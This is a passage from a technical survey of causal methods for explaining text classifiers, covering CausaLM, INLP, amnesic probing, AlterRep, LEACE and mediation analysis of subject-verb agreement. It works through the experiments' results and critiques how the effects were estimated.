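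The other two terms are the errors of two small classifiers, or heads, on top of the encoder. *L*<sub>cc</sub> is for the head that predicts a control concept, a likely confounder that the encoding should keep. *L*<sub>tc</sub> is for the head that predicts the treated concept, whose effect the researchers want to measure. Because *L*<sub>tc</sub> has a minus sign, the encoder's overall loss falls when this second head does worse.

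The treated-concept head must still learn its task, because otherwise its failure would not show that the encoder had removed the concept. Training normally works backwards through a network and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Feder and colleagues use gradient reversal, a technique from research on adapting models to new domains. They insert a layer between the encoder and the head that leaves values unchanged in the forward direction but multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward direction. Training therefore adjusts the head's parameters to lower *L*<sub>tc</sub> and the encoder's parameters to raise it. The constant λ sets the strength of the reversed gradient and was 1 in all experiments.

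If a concept is present in half of the examples and the encoding contains no information about it, the head minimizes its average loss by predicting 0.5 every time. That loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The encoder can temporarily raise the loss above this by making the head confidently wrong, but the head then learns to reverse its predictions. Successful training should therefore end with the head performing close to chance.

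The heads differ between the four experiments:

| Treated concept | The adversarial head predicts | The control head predicts | Task of the explained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | whether a hidden word is an adjective | the part of speech of the other words | sentiment |
| Topic | whether the topic is more prominent than in the median text | the same for a related topic | sentiment |
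| Gender | the gender of the person in the sentence | the person's race | mood |
| Race | the race of the person in the sentence | the person's gender | mood |

For adjectives, the researchers select every adjective in a text and an equal number of other words, so that random guessing is right half the time. This task is in tension with BERT's own task of predicting masked words. To fill the gap in "a … table" with "lovely", a model needs to represent that an adjective fits there, which the adversarial term discourages.

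In the restaurant reviews from the worked example, food and service agree 80% of the time, so anyone who knows the service can guess the food with 80% accuracy. An encoder can therefore hide the food completely only by hiding the service as well. A classifier built on that encoder would lose both, and the estimated effect of food would include some of the effect of service. A control head for service counters this by training the encoder to keep information about the service, but an encoder that keeps all of it also keeps some information about the food. When two concepts correlate strongly, no training procedure can fully remove one while fully keeping the other.

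### Two classifiers and one estimate

In the third stage, Feder and colleagues train one classifier on the original encoder, which they call BERT-O, and another on the counterfactual encoder, BERT-CF. Both learn the same task from the same labels. The researchers then run both on every text in the test set and compare the outputs. They call the result TReATE, for Textual Representation-based Average Treatment Effect, and define it as

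$$\text{TReATE} = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[z(f(\phi(X)))] - \mathbb{E}[z(f(\phi_{\text{CF}}(X)))] \,\right\rVert_1$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values. But the formula they use to estimate it from a test set *I* is

$$\widehat{\text{TReATE}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \left\lVert\, z(f(\phi_{\text{CF}}(x_i))) - z(f(\phi(x_i))) \,\right\rVert_1$$

These quantities differ because the definition averages the outputs over texts before taking absolute differences, while the estimator takes absolute differences for each text and then averages them. Suppose a concept shifts the probabilities of two classes by (+0.2, −0.2) in half of the texts and by (−0.2, +0.2) in the other half. The average shift is (0, 0), so the definition gives 0. Each text has an absolute shift of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the estimator gives 0.4.

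The second number is never smaller than the first, and they are equal only if each class probability moves in the same direction in every text. That is unlikely for adjectives, since deleting "wonderful" from a positive review should make it look less positive, while deleting "terrible" from a negative one should make it look less negative. Feder and colleagues also average absolute values to compute the true effects, so their estimates are at least comparable with their reference effects. However, neither matches their definition of the CaCE, which also averages before taking absolute values.

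If gender has an unsigned effect of 0.21 on a mood classifier, the classifier may be overpredicting joy in sentences about women, overpredicting anger, or overpredicting joy in some and anger in others. Identifying which group the classifier disadvantages requires the signed differences.

Random disagreement between the two classifiers also never cancels out. If they differ by 0.02 in each of two class probabilities, upwards as often as downwards, the average signed difference is zero, but the estimator returns 0.04 even for a concept that has no effect.

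### The reviews and the EEEC

For their experiments on adjectives and topics, Feder and colleagues combined reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and movies. They describe a set of 10,000 reviews, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative from each domain, but the training, development and test sets they list for the adjective experiments total 58,000, the combined size of the two source collections before any sampling. To make the counterfactual texts, a program tagged the parts of speech and deleted every adjective, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". Automatic deletion takes little work, but it can leave sentences ungrammatical.

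CausaLM introduced the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC) for gender and race. It extends an earlier collection of very short template sentences about a named person's feelings, which a classifier could solve by memorising the emotion words. The EEEC has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, with a median length of 14 words instead of 6. The researchers added places, relatives and times of day, along with emotion words that fit more than one of the four moods (anger, sadness, fear and joy). They also wrote 13 uninformative sentences and made three of them five times as likely as the other ten to accompany a given mood, so that the classifier could learn from something other than the emotion words.

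Each sentence has one counterfactual for gender and one for race. For gender, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym." For race, only the name changes, from Sara to Nia. Both concepts have two values, and race is marked only by first names, which are grouped in the corpus as European or African American.

The researchers made three versions of each dataset, which they call balanced, gentle and aggressive, with an increasingly strong correlation between the concept and the correct label. For adjectives, the gentle version omits the negative reviews with a high proportion of adjectives, and the aggressive version also omits the positive reviews with a low proportion. For gender, the balanced version assigns names at random. In the gentle version, 90% of the joyful sentences have female names and the other moods are evenly split. In the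 aggressive version, women also appear in only 10% of the sentences with other moods. These are the resulting correlations:

| Concept | Balanced | Gentle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.400 | 0.760 |
| Topic | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.127 |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.245 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.242 |

A classifier that learns from the aggressive version has good reason to use the concept, so its true effect should be larger there.

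### Estimated and true effects

In the next table, the true effect is the average absolute difference between the BERT-O classifier's outputs on each text and on its counterfactual. The plain comparison is the same one that gave 0.54 for the restaurant reviews. INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection, 2020) removes a concept from an existing encoding by projection and has no control concepts. The researchers applied it only to gender and race.

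| Concept | Version | True effect | TReATE | Plain comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
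| Race | balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

TReATE is never off by more than 0.039, and its average error over the nine rows is 0.024. That error is small relative to the large effects but not the small ones. All three estimates for adjectives and the one for race in the aggressive version are within 7% of the true value. But the estimate for race in the balanced version is more than three times the true effect, and TReATE ranks the balanced version above the gentle one, the reverse of the true order.

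A weak correlation in the training data barely changed how much the classifiers relied on a concept, but a strong one raised the true effect of race from 0.014 to 0.345. Gender had a true effect of 0.086 even in the balanced version, where it did not help predict the mood. Feder and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's encoding already contained gender information that influences later classifiers.

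The plain comparison looks much worse, but the test is not quite fair because this method averages the outputs before taking absolute values. Opposite shifts therefore cancel, whereas they still count in the true effects. This probably explains some of the gap between 0.010 and 0.397 for adjectives. The plain comparison's value of 0.080 for race in the balanced version also looks like a misprint, because the lower bound of its confidence interval (0.02) is above the upper bound (0.014). If both 0.080 and 0.02 are missing a zero, the value would be 0.008 and the interval 0.002 to 0.014. The plain comparison would then be closer than TReATE to the true effect of 0.014.

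INLP overestimates every effect, "possibly because" it preserves no control concept, as Feder and colleagues cautiously put it.

This explanation does not fit the balanced data well. Names are random in those data, so gender and race should be almost unrelated and a control task would have little to correct, yet INLP's estimate of the effect of race is still 0.591. The choice of classifier may matter more. INLP needs a single vector per text, so the researchers applied it only to BERT's summary vector and trained a logistic regression on the result, while the original classifier had the encodings of all the words. The comparison therefore does not show that erasing a concept by projection must overestimate its effect. *Explaining Text Classifiers* (2024) used projection methods of this kind to produce counterfactual representations from an existing encoder.

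Another baseline, the gap in accuracy between texts with and without the concept, ranged from 0.002 to 0.074. For adjectives and gender, the true effect was much larger in the aggressive version than in the balanced one, but this baseline was no higher.

### Topics, which have no true effect to compare with

Feder and colleagues had no counterfactual texts for topics, so they could only check whether their estimates of topic effects were plausible. A movie review is still a movie review after its adjectives are deleted, but removing its topic leaves almost nothing, and changing the topic means rewriting the review.

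CausaLM identified 50 topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. For movies, it used the topic whose share of the text was highest in movie reviews relative to other reviews as the treatment, and the runner-up as the control. The topic shares in a text add up to one, so a text with less of one topic must have more of another, and every topic is a potential confounder for the rest.

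| Movies topic | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the text | 0.014 | 0.225 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.281 |
| TReATE, balanced | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.207 |
| TReATE, gentle | 0.204 | 0.235 | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.260 |
| TReATE, aggressive | 0.315 | 0.492 | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.605 |

The estimate is highest for movie reviews in every version, with DVD reviews second or tied for second. An equivalent test with a books topic gave the highest values for book reviews. Feder and colleagues see this pattern as support for the method.

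The kitchen column is harder to explain. The movies topic makes up 0.2% of the average kitchen review, but removing it apparently changes the classifier's output by 0.147, about 70% of the change for movie reviews. The classifier may have used the absence of the topic as a clue, since the adversarial head also has to recognise texts that are not about movies. If it did not, much of the 0.147 must come from differences between the two classifiers that are unrelated to movies.

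Topics also provide the only numerical test of the control concepts. Adding a second control topic changed the estimate for movie reviews from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced version, from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle one and from 0.605 to 0.607 in the aggressive one. The two decreases would be expected if the first control had left some confounding. But Feder and colleagues report no estimate without any control concept, so how much error the control head prevents is unknown.

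### Checks on the counterfactual encoder

Some checks do not require counterfactual texts, so researchers can also use them on real data. To test whether the concept was gone, Feder and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it from each encoding. With the original BERT, some reached almost 100% accuracy. With BERT-CF, accuracy was only slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, but stayed further above chance for race and topics. The researchers call this a sanity check, because a classifier's failure to find a concept does not prove that the encoding contains no trace of it.

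They tested the control concepts in the same way, and accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. They also tracked the training losses, which showed that the adversarial task disturbed the encoder at first but usually settled within one or two of the five passes through the data. BERT-CF eventually predicted hidden words about as well as BERT-MLM, a copy given the same extra training on the same texts without the added heads. For adjectives and topics, BERT-CF's loss was lower.

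The strongest sign that the concept had been removed comes from a test of bias. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data, where the concept is a useful shortcut, and tested them on the balanced data, where it is not. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Concept | BERT-O | BERT-MLM | BERT-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Topics | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
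| Gender | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

BERT-MLM is slightly worse than BERT-O throughout, so extra training alone did not help and the improvement must come from the added heads. The BERT-CF classifiers also classified the mood correctly in 97% of the EEEC sentences, so removing information about gender or race cannot have removed much information about mood. BERT-CF is therefore useful for reducing bias, whether or not TReATE accurately measures the original classifier's behaviour.

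### The causal graph

CausaLM requires its user to draw a causal graph and choose the control concepts from it. Feder and colleagues argue that methods without an explicit graph also make assumptions about the world but leave them unstated. In an appendix, they imagine a doctor who writes long, wordy notes and treats many severely depressed patients. A model could learn to associate the style with depression and then fail on another doctor's notes. Word length could serve as a proxy for style when measuring its effect, but the section of a note that lists the patient's pulse and temperature has short words whoever writes it, so the section is a possible confounder. The sanity checks can show whether an encoding has kept the control concepts the user chose, but not whether the user overlooked one.

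The graph also determines which effect TReATE estimates. If a patient's depression influences the doctor's recommendation, removing depression from the encoding also removes part of the recommendation, so TReATE includes the indirect effect. A control head for the recommendation would move the estimate towards the direct effect, but it would work against the adversarial head, as with food and service.

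### Whether the concept can be separated

The movies topic has "acting", "plot" and "bad" among its ten most typical words, so an encoder that hides the topic may also lose some of the sentiment, which the classifier is supposed to predict. In the adjective experiment, the encoder may instead remove too little. The adversarial head tests whether the encoding reveals that a word is an adjective, but an encoder could hide this and still represent that a review contains the word "terrible". The researchers obtained the true effect by deleting the adjectives, which also removes their meaning. The estimated and true effects nevertheless agree closely, and it is not obvious why.

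For gender and race, the method removes a concept while the counterfactual texts switch it. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation and point to the good results. But the two operations should not give the same number. Suppose a classifier gives joy a probability of 0.6 for a woman, 0.4 for a man and 0.5 when the encoding contains no gender. Switching the gender changes the probability by 0.2, and removing it changes the probability by 0.1. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and the probability without gender lies between the other two, removal has on average exactly half the effect of a switch.

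In the balanced EEEC, a method that removed only the concept should therefore give about 0.043 for gender and 0.007 for race. CausaLM gave 0.125 and 0.046. Its agreement with the true effects of 0.086 and 0.014 may partly result from errors that offset each other.

### Whether the second classifier is comparable

CausaLM aims to explain the BERT-O classifier, but it compares that classifier's outputs with those of a second classifier, which has learned to predict without the concept. This can distort the estimate. For the restaurant reviews, suppose that the labels follow the probabilities in the worked example, from 0.9 when food and service are both good to 0.2 when both are bad. A new classifier with access only to the service will learn to use it as a substitute for the food. It will output the average for each group of reviews, 0.84 when the service is good and 0.26 when it is bad. These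 scores differ from the original ones by 0.06 in the 80 reviews where food and service agree and by 0.24 in the other 20, an average of 0.096. Setting the food to a neutral value in the original formula would change every score by 0.15, so retraining hides about a third of the effect.

Other differences between the classifiers push the estimate upwards. BERT-CF, unlike BERT-O, has had extra training on the task's texts. Feder and colleagues planned to measure the effect of this training by comparing BERT-O with BERT-MLM, but they report no values for that comparison. They do mention that using BERT-MLM instead of BERT-O as the starting point gave very similar results, which suggests that the extra training accounts for little of the estimate.

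The estimate still includes variation between training runs. Two classifiers with different random starting values will disagree on some texts even if they use the same encoder, and an unsigned average counts every disagreement as an effect. The list of settings contains a single random seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the variation between texts. The dummy concept that Goyal and colleagues proposed for images would have been a useful test. Training an encoder to forget a random label and then computing TReATE for that label would show how large the estimate is when the true effect is zero.

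Feder and colleagues acknowledged that the EEEC has exact counterfactuals but artificial language, while the reviews are natural but have counterfactuals made by deleting words. They called for a dataset with both natural text and precise counterfactuals. CEBaB provided one in 2022, and CausaLM was among the methods tested on it.

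## 2020 to 2023: erasing a concept from a trained representation

CausaLM compares two separately trained classifiers, so its estimate includes every other difference between them. The alternative is to keep the parameters of the model being explained and edit its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Researchers fit a projection that removes the concept from these numbers, apply it while the model runs, and compare the new output with the original.

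### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that overestimated every effect in the CausaLM experiments. Their main aim was to stop classifiers from using gender or race. INLP has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state *h*, and its weights form a direction *w*.
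2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along *w*:

$$Ph = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

After the second step, the weighted sum is zero for every state, so the first classifier is useless. The set of points where the sum is zero is the nullspace of *w*.

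For example, suppose restaurant reviews rate service and food as +1 if good and −1 if bad, and all four combinations are equally common. A model's hidden state for each review has two numbers. The first is the service score, and the second is the sum of the service and food scores.

| Service | Food | Hidden state | After one projection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
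| good | bad | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| bad | good | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| bad | bad | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

The best linear classifier for food subtracts the first number from the second, so *w* = (−1, 1). The subtraction cancels the service and gives +1 for good food and −1 for bad. Projecting onto the nullspace of *w* moves each review to the nearest point where the two numbers are equal. Some information about food survives, because a classifier that labels only values above 1 as good food is still right for three of the four reviews. INLP therefore removes a second direction, which in two dimensions leaves nothing, so the information about service is lost too.

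Real hidden states have far more dimensions, 768 in the usual version of BERT, which lets much more information about a concept survive erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for single words. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP lowered this to 54.4%, and 35 rounds lowered it to 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. Information about gender is evidently spread over many directions that people would not think of.

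### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to estimate how much a model relies on a linguistic property. They erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's final hidden states and had BERT predict the words from what remained. They measured how much accuracy fell and how much BERT's probability distribution over words changed. The second measure is closer to an individual causal concept effect, although it has no sign.

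Deleting dozens of directions could lower BERT's accuracy whatever information they contain, so the researchers added two controls. The random-direction control deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. The selectivity control gave BERT the correct label of the erased property as 32 extra numbers and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

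The table shows the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any erasure was 94%. All columns except the first are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | BERT after erasure | BERT after random deletion | BERT with label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
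| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT's representations lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. When BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, the loss was mostly on function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of".

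The result for dependencies is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 directions, and deleting that many at random was enough to reduce BERT's accuracy to 12.3%. When words were hidden, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions available, and both kinds of deletion left accuracy at 4.67%.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that how well a probe can decode a property does not predict how much BERT uses it. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (about 0.09 in magnitude, *p* = 0.871). But they calculated it from only six properties and did not adjust for the random-direction control. Subtracting the damage caused by deleting random directions shrinks the effect of dependencies from 87 points to 5 and raises the rank correlation to about 0.58, which could also be chance with so few properties. The researchers warn against ranking properties by these effects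 because INLP removed such different amounts for each.

The phrase boundaries are better evidence that BERT's final layer contains information the model doesn't need for predicting the word. A probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions.

### Moving a representation across the boundary

Amnesic probing, like CausaLM, removes a concept instead of changing its value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) adapted INLP to change the value. Its method, AlterRep, keeps the directions that INLP finds and moves the hidden state along them.

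They tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between "is" and "are". In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" falls outside the clause "the officers love" and agrees with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should assign a higher probability to "are", which agrees with "officers".

INLP supplied eight directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. Let each *w* be one of these directions, with length 1 and pointing towards "inside", and let *h*<sub>N</sub> be the part of the hidden state that remains when all eight are removed. The two counterfactual states are

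$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w^\top h|\, w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{w} |w^\top h|\, w$$

All eight classifiers label *h*<sup>+</sup> as inside the clause and *h*<sup>−</sup> as outside it. The constant α sets the strength of the push and was 4 in the main experiments. With α = 1, a state on the wrong side of a boundary moves to its mirror image on the other side.

Before the intervention, BERT gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8% in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7 of 12. Encoding it as outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. The low starting probability left little room for improvement, but in the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the error fell by up to 16 points.

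The interventions had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause or on those whose two nouns agreed in number. Random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should not depend on whether the nouns match. Ravfogel and colleagues used only past-tense verbs to find the directions, because most of these verbs have the same form in the singular and plural. Directions found with one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less strongly.

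Probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but moving the hidden state had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

### What LEACE guarantees

INLP removes directions until its classifiers fail, and has no exact rule for how much to remove. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived one. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit of the form *r*(*h*) = *Ph* + *b* that gives every value of the concept the same average hidden state:

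$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(H) - H \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(H) \mid C = c] = \mathbb{E}[r(H)] \ \text{ for every } c$$

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average hidden state. So if every group has the same average hidden state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for the standard losses used in training. Belrose and colleagues proved the converse, that if no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess on these losses, the groups' averages must be equal.

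LEACE erases a concept without repeated training. It rescales the hidden states so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the part that correlates with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling.

The four reviews in the INLP example come from the appendix to *LEACE*, with the names "food" and "service" added. Their average state is (0, 1) with good food and (0, −1) with bad food. Setting the second number to zero makes the averages equal and changes the states by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which reduces the average change to 1. Reviews with good service become (1, 1) and those with bad service become (−1, −1), whether the food is good or bad, so LEACE preserves the service information that INLP erased.

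LEACE removed a single direction from BERT's encodings of short biographies, after which a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose reviews with good food have the values 1, 1 and −2 on some direction, and reviews with bad food have −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but a nonlinear classifier that labels 1 and −2 as good food is always right. Even a linear classifier with a cut-off at zero is right for four of the six, because equal averages limit how low its expected loss can be, not how accurate it can be.

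This matters because most of a language model is nonlinear. After INLP had erased gender from the GloVe vectors so that a linear classifier could only guess it, a small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers could restore erased information. When they removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So even if erasing a concept doesn't change the output, the model may still use the concept.

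*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks to remove nonlinear information as well. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

### Erasing more than the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the classifier INLP trains to locate a concept may also use other features. They prove that this can happen even when separate parts of the hidden state hold the concept and the features for the model's main task, and the concept's part alone is enough to predict the concept perfectly. A classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between two groups will still use the task features if they help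 separate the examples nearest the boundary. INLP then removes a direction that mixes concept and task features.

The restaurant example shows similar mixing. A classifier that uses only the first number gives both reviews with good service a score of 1, regardless of the food. After one round of INLP, which was meant to remove the food concept, the same classifier scores them 1.5 and 0.5, so its output now depends on food.

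To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. Erasing the concept should then make no difference. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept. INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% under the same condition. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that all these classifiers relied on the concept.

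Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the concept and the label agreed in 80% of the texts, the researchers stopped INLP when accuracy began to fall. Changing the concept in the text then moved the classifier's prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Adversarial training, which CausaLM also uses, had similar faults in their tests and could make a classifier start using a concept it had ignored.

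### Smaller edits and correlated concepts

Later methods partly address this objection by removing less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) projected out only the difference between the two group averages. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

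Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech with LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information about parts of speech, while LEACE removed 17. INLP affected BERT's predictions most when applied at layer 6, and LEACE when applied at layer 11. The choice of method therefore changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

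*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with the two newer methods, using the original controls. In two of three cases, random deletion harmed the main task more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and accuracy recovered better with them when the researchers restored the correct labels. The results cast doubt on the earlier INLP estimates but support the idea behind amnesic probing.

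Correlated concepts remain a problem for the newer methods, as they were for CausaLM. Take the 100 restaurant reviews in which food and service agree 80% of the time, and suppose that the hidden state stores them as two separate numbers, each +1 or −1. The service averages 0.6 when the food is good and −0.6 when it is bad. To make these averages equal, LEACE sets the food number to zero and subtracts 0.6 times the food from the service number:

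| Food | Service | Reviews | Service number before | Service number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| good | bad | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| bad | good | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| bad | bad | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |

A classifier that uses only the service number is unaffected by food, but erasing food changes its input by 0.6 in every review. In an unsigned estimate, this change would appear as an effect of food. The erasure is also incomplete. Among reviews with good service, 0.4 always means good food and 1.6 always means bad food, so a linear classifier trained only on those reviews would predict food quality perfectly.

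In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender might be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. They therefore trained each INLP classifier on a single profession, chosen at random. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this problem conditional attribute leakage and also imposes a constraint within each class of the main task. Another recent method, SPLINCE, prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label.

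In the restaurant example, fitting LEACE on equal numbers of all four kinds of review would leave the service number unchanged. But this requires service labels, just as a control concept in CausaLM requires labels.

### States the model never produces

Even a perfectly targeted edit may create a hidden state that no text would produce. In the example with four reviews, the state for good service and good food is (1, 2). AlterRep changes it to (2, 1) with α = 1 and to (3.5, −0.5) with α = 4. The real state for good service and bad food is (1, 0). The model has never had to process the two edited states, so its output for them may reveal little about how it treats bad food.

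*LEACE* reports signs of this problem in large models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, fitting each layer's projection after erasing the concept from earlier layers. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that also prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column is for a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

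| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information and that SAL alone would have overestimated its effect. LEACE probably overestimates it too, at least for Pythia 12B, which did worse after erasure than the baseline that ignores context. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should still gain something from the surrounding words. In early experiments, LEACE also made the hidden states of some models grow until the computation failed, so the researchers had to limit the size of those states.

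*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside a model's natural range. These states can be harmless, but they can also activate normally inactive parts of the network and so give misleading support to a hypothesis. The paper also proposes a training loss that improved interventions on synthetic tasks.

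Random deletion is only a partial safeguard, because it may change the hidden states less than erasing a concept does. A specific prediction about the output, as in the relative-clause experiment, is less likely to come true by accident. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measured how fully an intervention changes the intended concept (completeness) and how well it preserves others (selectivity). AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, the best combination of the methods tested, while INLP was selective but incomplete. AlterRep did so with α = 0.1, a much weaker push than in the relative-clause experiment.

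These scores depend on what classifiers can detect in the hidden states. A more direct test compares the model's output after an intervention with its output on a text in which the concept has actually changed. CEBaB applied this test to INLP, and LIBERTy applied it to LEACE.

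## 2021 to 2026: mediation analysis after the gender-bias study

Erasing a concept can leave a model with a hidden state that no text would produce. Mediation analysis reduces this risk by copying internal values from the model's run on another input. After the study of gender bias in GPT-2, researchers applied the method to grammar, factual knowledge and sentiment, in models with up to eight billion parameters.

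### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied how models choose between verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". Their edit changes the subject's grammatical number, for example from "The athlete" to "The athletes". The measure *y* is the probability of the verb form that was wrong before the edit, divided by the probability of the form that was right before it.

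Changing the subject's number makes the previously wrong verb form correct, so the total effect is the product of the model's preferences for the correct form in the two sentences, minus 1. Suppose a model favours "confuses" by 40 to 1 after "The athlete" and "confuse" by 50 to 1 after "The athletes". Then *y* rises from 1/40 to 50, and the total effect is 40 × 50 − 1 = 1,999.

The researchers sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In two structures, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In two others, one or two adverbs come between the subject and verb. In the last two, another noun comes between them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

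When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender bias. A large effect is a good sign here, because grammar determines the correct verb form and the model is trained to predict it. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects. Adverbs increased the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while an intervening noun reduced it.

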